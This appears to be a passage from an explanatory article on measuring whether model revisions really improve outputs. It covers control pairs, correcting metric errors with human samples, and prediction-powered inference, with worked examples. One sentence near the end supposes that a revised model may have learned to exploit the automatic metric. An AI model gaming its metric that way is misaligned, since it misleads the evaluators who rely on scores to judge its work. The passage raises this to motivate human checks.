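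Having two people judge every pair is usually less efficient than having them judge different pairs, because their verdicts on the same pair partly repeat each other. But researchers need both people to judge some of the same pairs to measure agreement, which was low for scientific paragraphs.

Control pairs show how often readers report a difference that doesn't matter. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, used such pairs to test metrics. In 1,031 of their pairs, one version contains a planted error, such as "king" instead of "duke". Another 334 are controls, whose versions differ only in acceptable ways, such as sentence breaks or a name repeated in Chinese characters. People who knew Classical Chinese checked the pairs.

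The same design can test readers. Planted errors show whether they are paying attention, and harmless variations show how often they report a preference without good reason. Suppose readers prefer one version in 25% of the harmless pairs and 70% of the real ones. If they notice every real difference, the share *s* of real pairs with a discernible difference satisfies 0.70 = *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*), so *s* is 60%. Pairs of independent first attempts are another control. If the higher-scoring attempt stands in for the revision, any preference for it comes from selecting by score.

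The sample should also cover the full range of score gains, including falls, which the count of visible improvements in charts left out. Suppose people inspect 100 outputs from each of three groups:

| Score change | Share of changed outputs | Net improvement in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 20% | −20% |
| Rose slightly | 50% | +4% |
| Rose a lot | 30% | +40% |

Weighting each group by its share gives an overall net improvement of 10%, whereas inspecting only the large gains would suggest 40%. Comparing the groups also shows whether a larger gain makes a visible improvement more likely. But sampling the groups equally doesn't necessarily reduce the number of judgments needed for the overall figure. When Lee replayed existing votes, concentrating on the most informative kinds of prompt didn't help on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, it raised average power only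 from 6.7% to 8.1%.

### Correcting a metric's errors

A few hundred human judgments can also correct thousands of automatic ones. von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, worked this out for metrics that mark an output as acceptable or not. The same calculation applies to a metric that marks a revision as improved or not:

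true share improved = (*m* + *η* − 1) / (*ρ* + *η* − 1)

Here *m* is the share of revisions that the metric marks as improved, *ρ* is the share of real improvements that it marks as improved, and *η* is the share of other revisions that it marks as not improved. People estimate *ρ* and *η* by inspecting a sample of revisions.

Suppose a metric marks 60% of 10,000 revisions as improved, and inspection gives estimates of 0.8 for *ρ* and 0.6 for *η*. The corrected share is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.6 − 1), or 50%. If *η* were 0.55, it would be 43%, so the correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. Errors in these estimates matter more when the metric is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero.

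Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that, with a metric that is right 70% of the time, 2,500 human ratings and 10,000 automatic ones can detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two systems. Detecting the same difference with human ratings alone would take 5,000. But this calculation assumes that the metric's error rates are known. In a translation example where they had to estimate those rates, BLEU was right only about 52% of the time. Adding 10,000 BLEU scores to 100 human ratings reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.1 points to 12.0, and even a billion more scores would not have reduced it further.

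The later study by Deriu and colleagues extends the correction to wins, ties and losses. Without correction, the metrics matched the human evaluation on only about half of the system pairs. Their most common error was showing a significant difference where the human evaluation found none.

They also collected human ratings in batches and stopped once a comparison was settled. On average, this took 43% of the usual number of ratings without any metric and 40% with one, so nearly all of the saving came from stopping early. But testing after every batch makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. In translation, the method found differences in 35% of system pairs where the full human evaluation had found none, even when it used only human ratings. Repeated testing may be part of the reason.

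### Combining score gains with human judgments

*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, starts from the human result and uses the metric only to make it more precise. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to comparisons between models. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a different team from the one behind RARR, adapted it to differences between two translations of the same text. For revisions, the estimate is

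net improvement = *H* + *λ*(*G*₂ − *G*₁)

where *H* is the average human judgment in the inspected sample, counting +1 for better, −1 for worse and 0 for a tie. *G*₁ is the average score gain in that sample, and *G*₂ is the average among the outputs nobody inspected. If the sample happens to contain unusually small score gains, the formula adjusts the human result upwards. The best value of *λ* is

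*λ* = Cov(human judgment, score gain) / [(1 + *L*/*U*) × Var(score gain)]

for *L* inspected and *U* uninspected outputs.

Suppose a model changes 5,000 translations, and people inspect a random 200. They find 74 better, 54 worse and 72 tied, so *H* is +10%. The average COMET gain is 0.012 in the sample and 0.015 in the other 4,800. If COMET gains have a standard deviation of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.3 with the human judgments, *λ* is about 5.7. Multiplying *λ* by the 0.003 difference in average gain adds 1.7 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 11.7%. The 95% margin of error shrinks only from 11.0 to 10.5 points. With a correlation of 0.7, it would shrink to 8.0 points.

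When there are many more automatic scores than human judgments, the share of human judgments saved is approximately the square of the correlation between the two. Across the six translation datasets that Gao and colleagues examined, the average correlation between metrics and human ratings was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between translations. At a correlation of 0.25, automatic scores save about 6% of the human judgments.

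LLM judges can do better. In the 2026 translation competition, the best ones had a correlation of about 0.74 for differences between systems. That would reduce the number of human judgments needed by more than half, though the reduction would probably be smaller for light revisions.

If a judge only picks a winner, the number of human inspections it saves depends on how often it agrees with people. The following estimates assume that there are no ties and that preferences are split nearly evenly.

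| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation | Judgments saved | Still needed to detect 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 754 |
| 68% | 0.37 | 13% | 679 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 502 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 283 |

The second row is realistic for general chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons, excluding ties.

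A poor metric makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the result. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time when they were based only on an LLM judge, and close to 95% of the time when they combined the judge with human ratings. This matters for revision because a model may have learned to exploit the metric, which would make error rates from an earlier study misleading. The human sample avoids this problem because it comes from the revised outputs themselves.

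The guarantee depends on how people choose the sample, and the formula can't correct for inspecting only the most interesting changes. Researchers can sample equally from groups with different score gains if they calculate an estimate for each group and weight it by the group's size. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test could produce too many false positives when the sample is very small. They recommend a *permutation test*, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large average.
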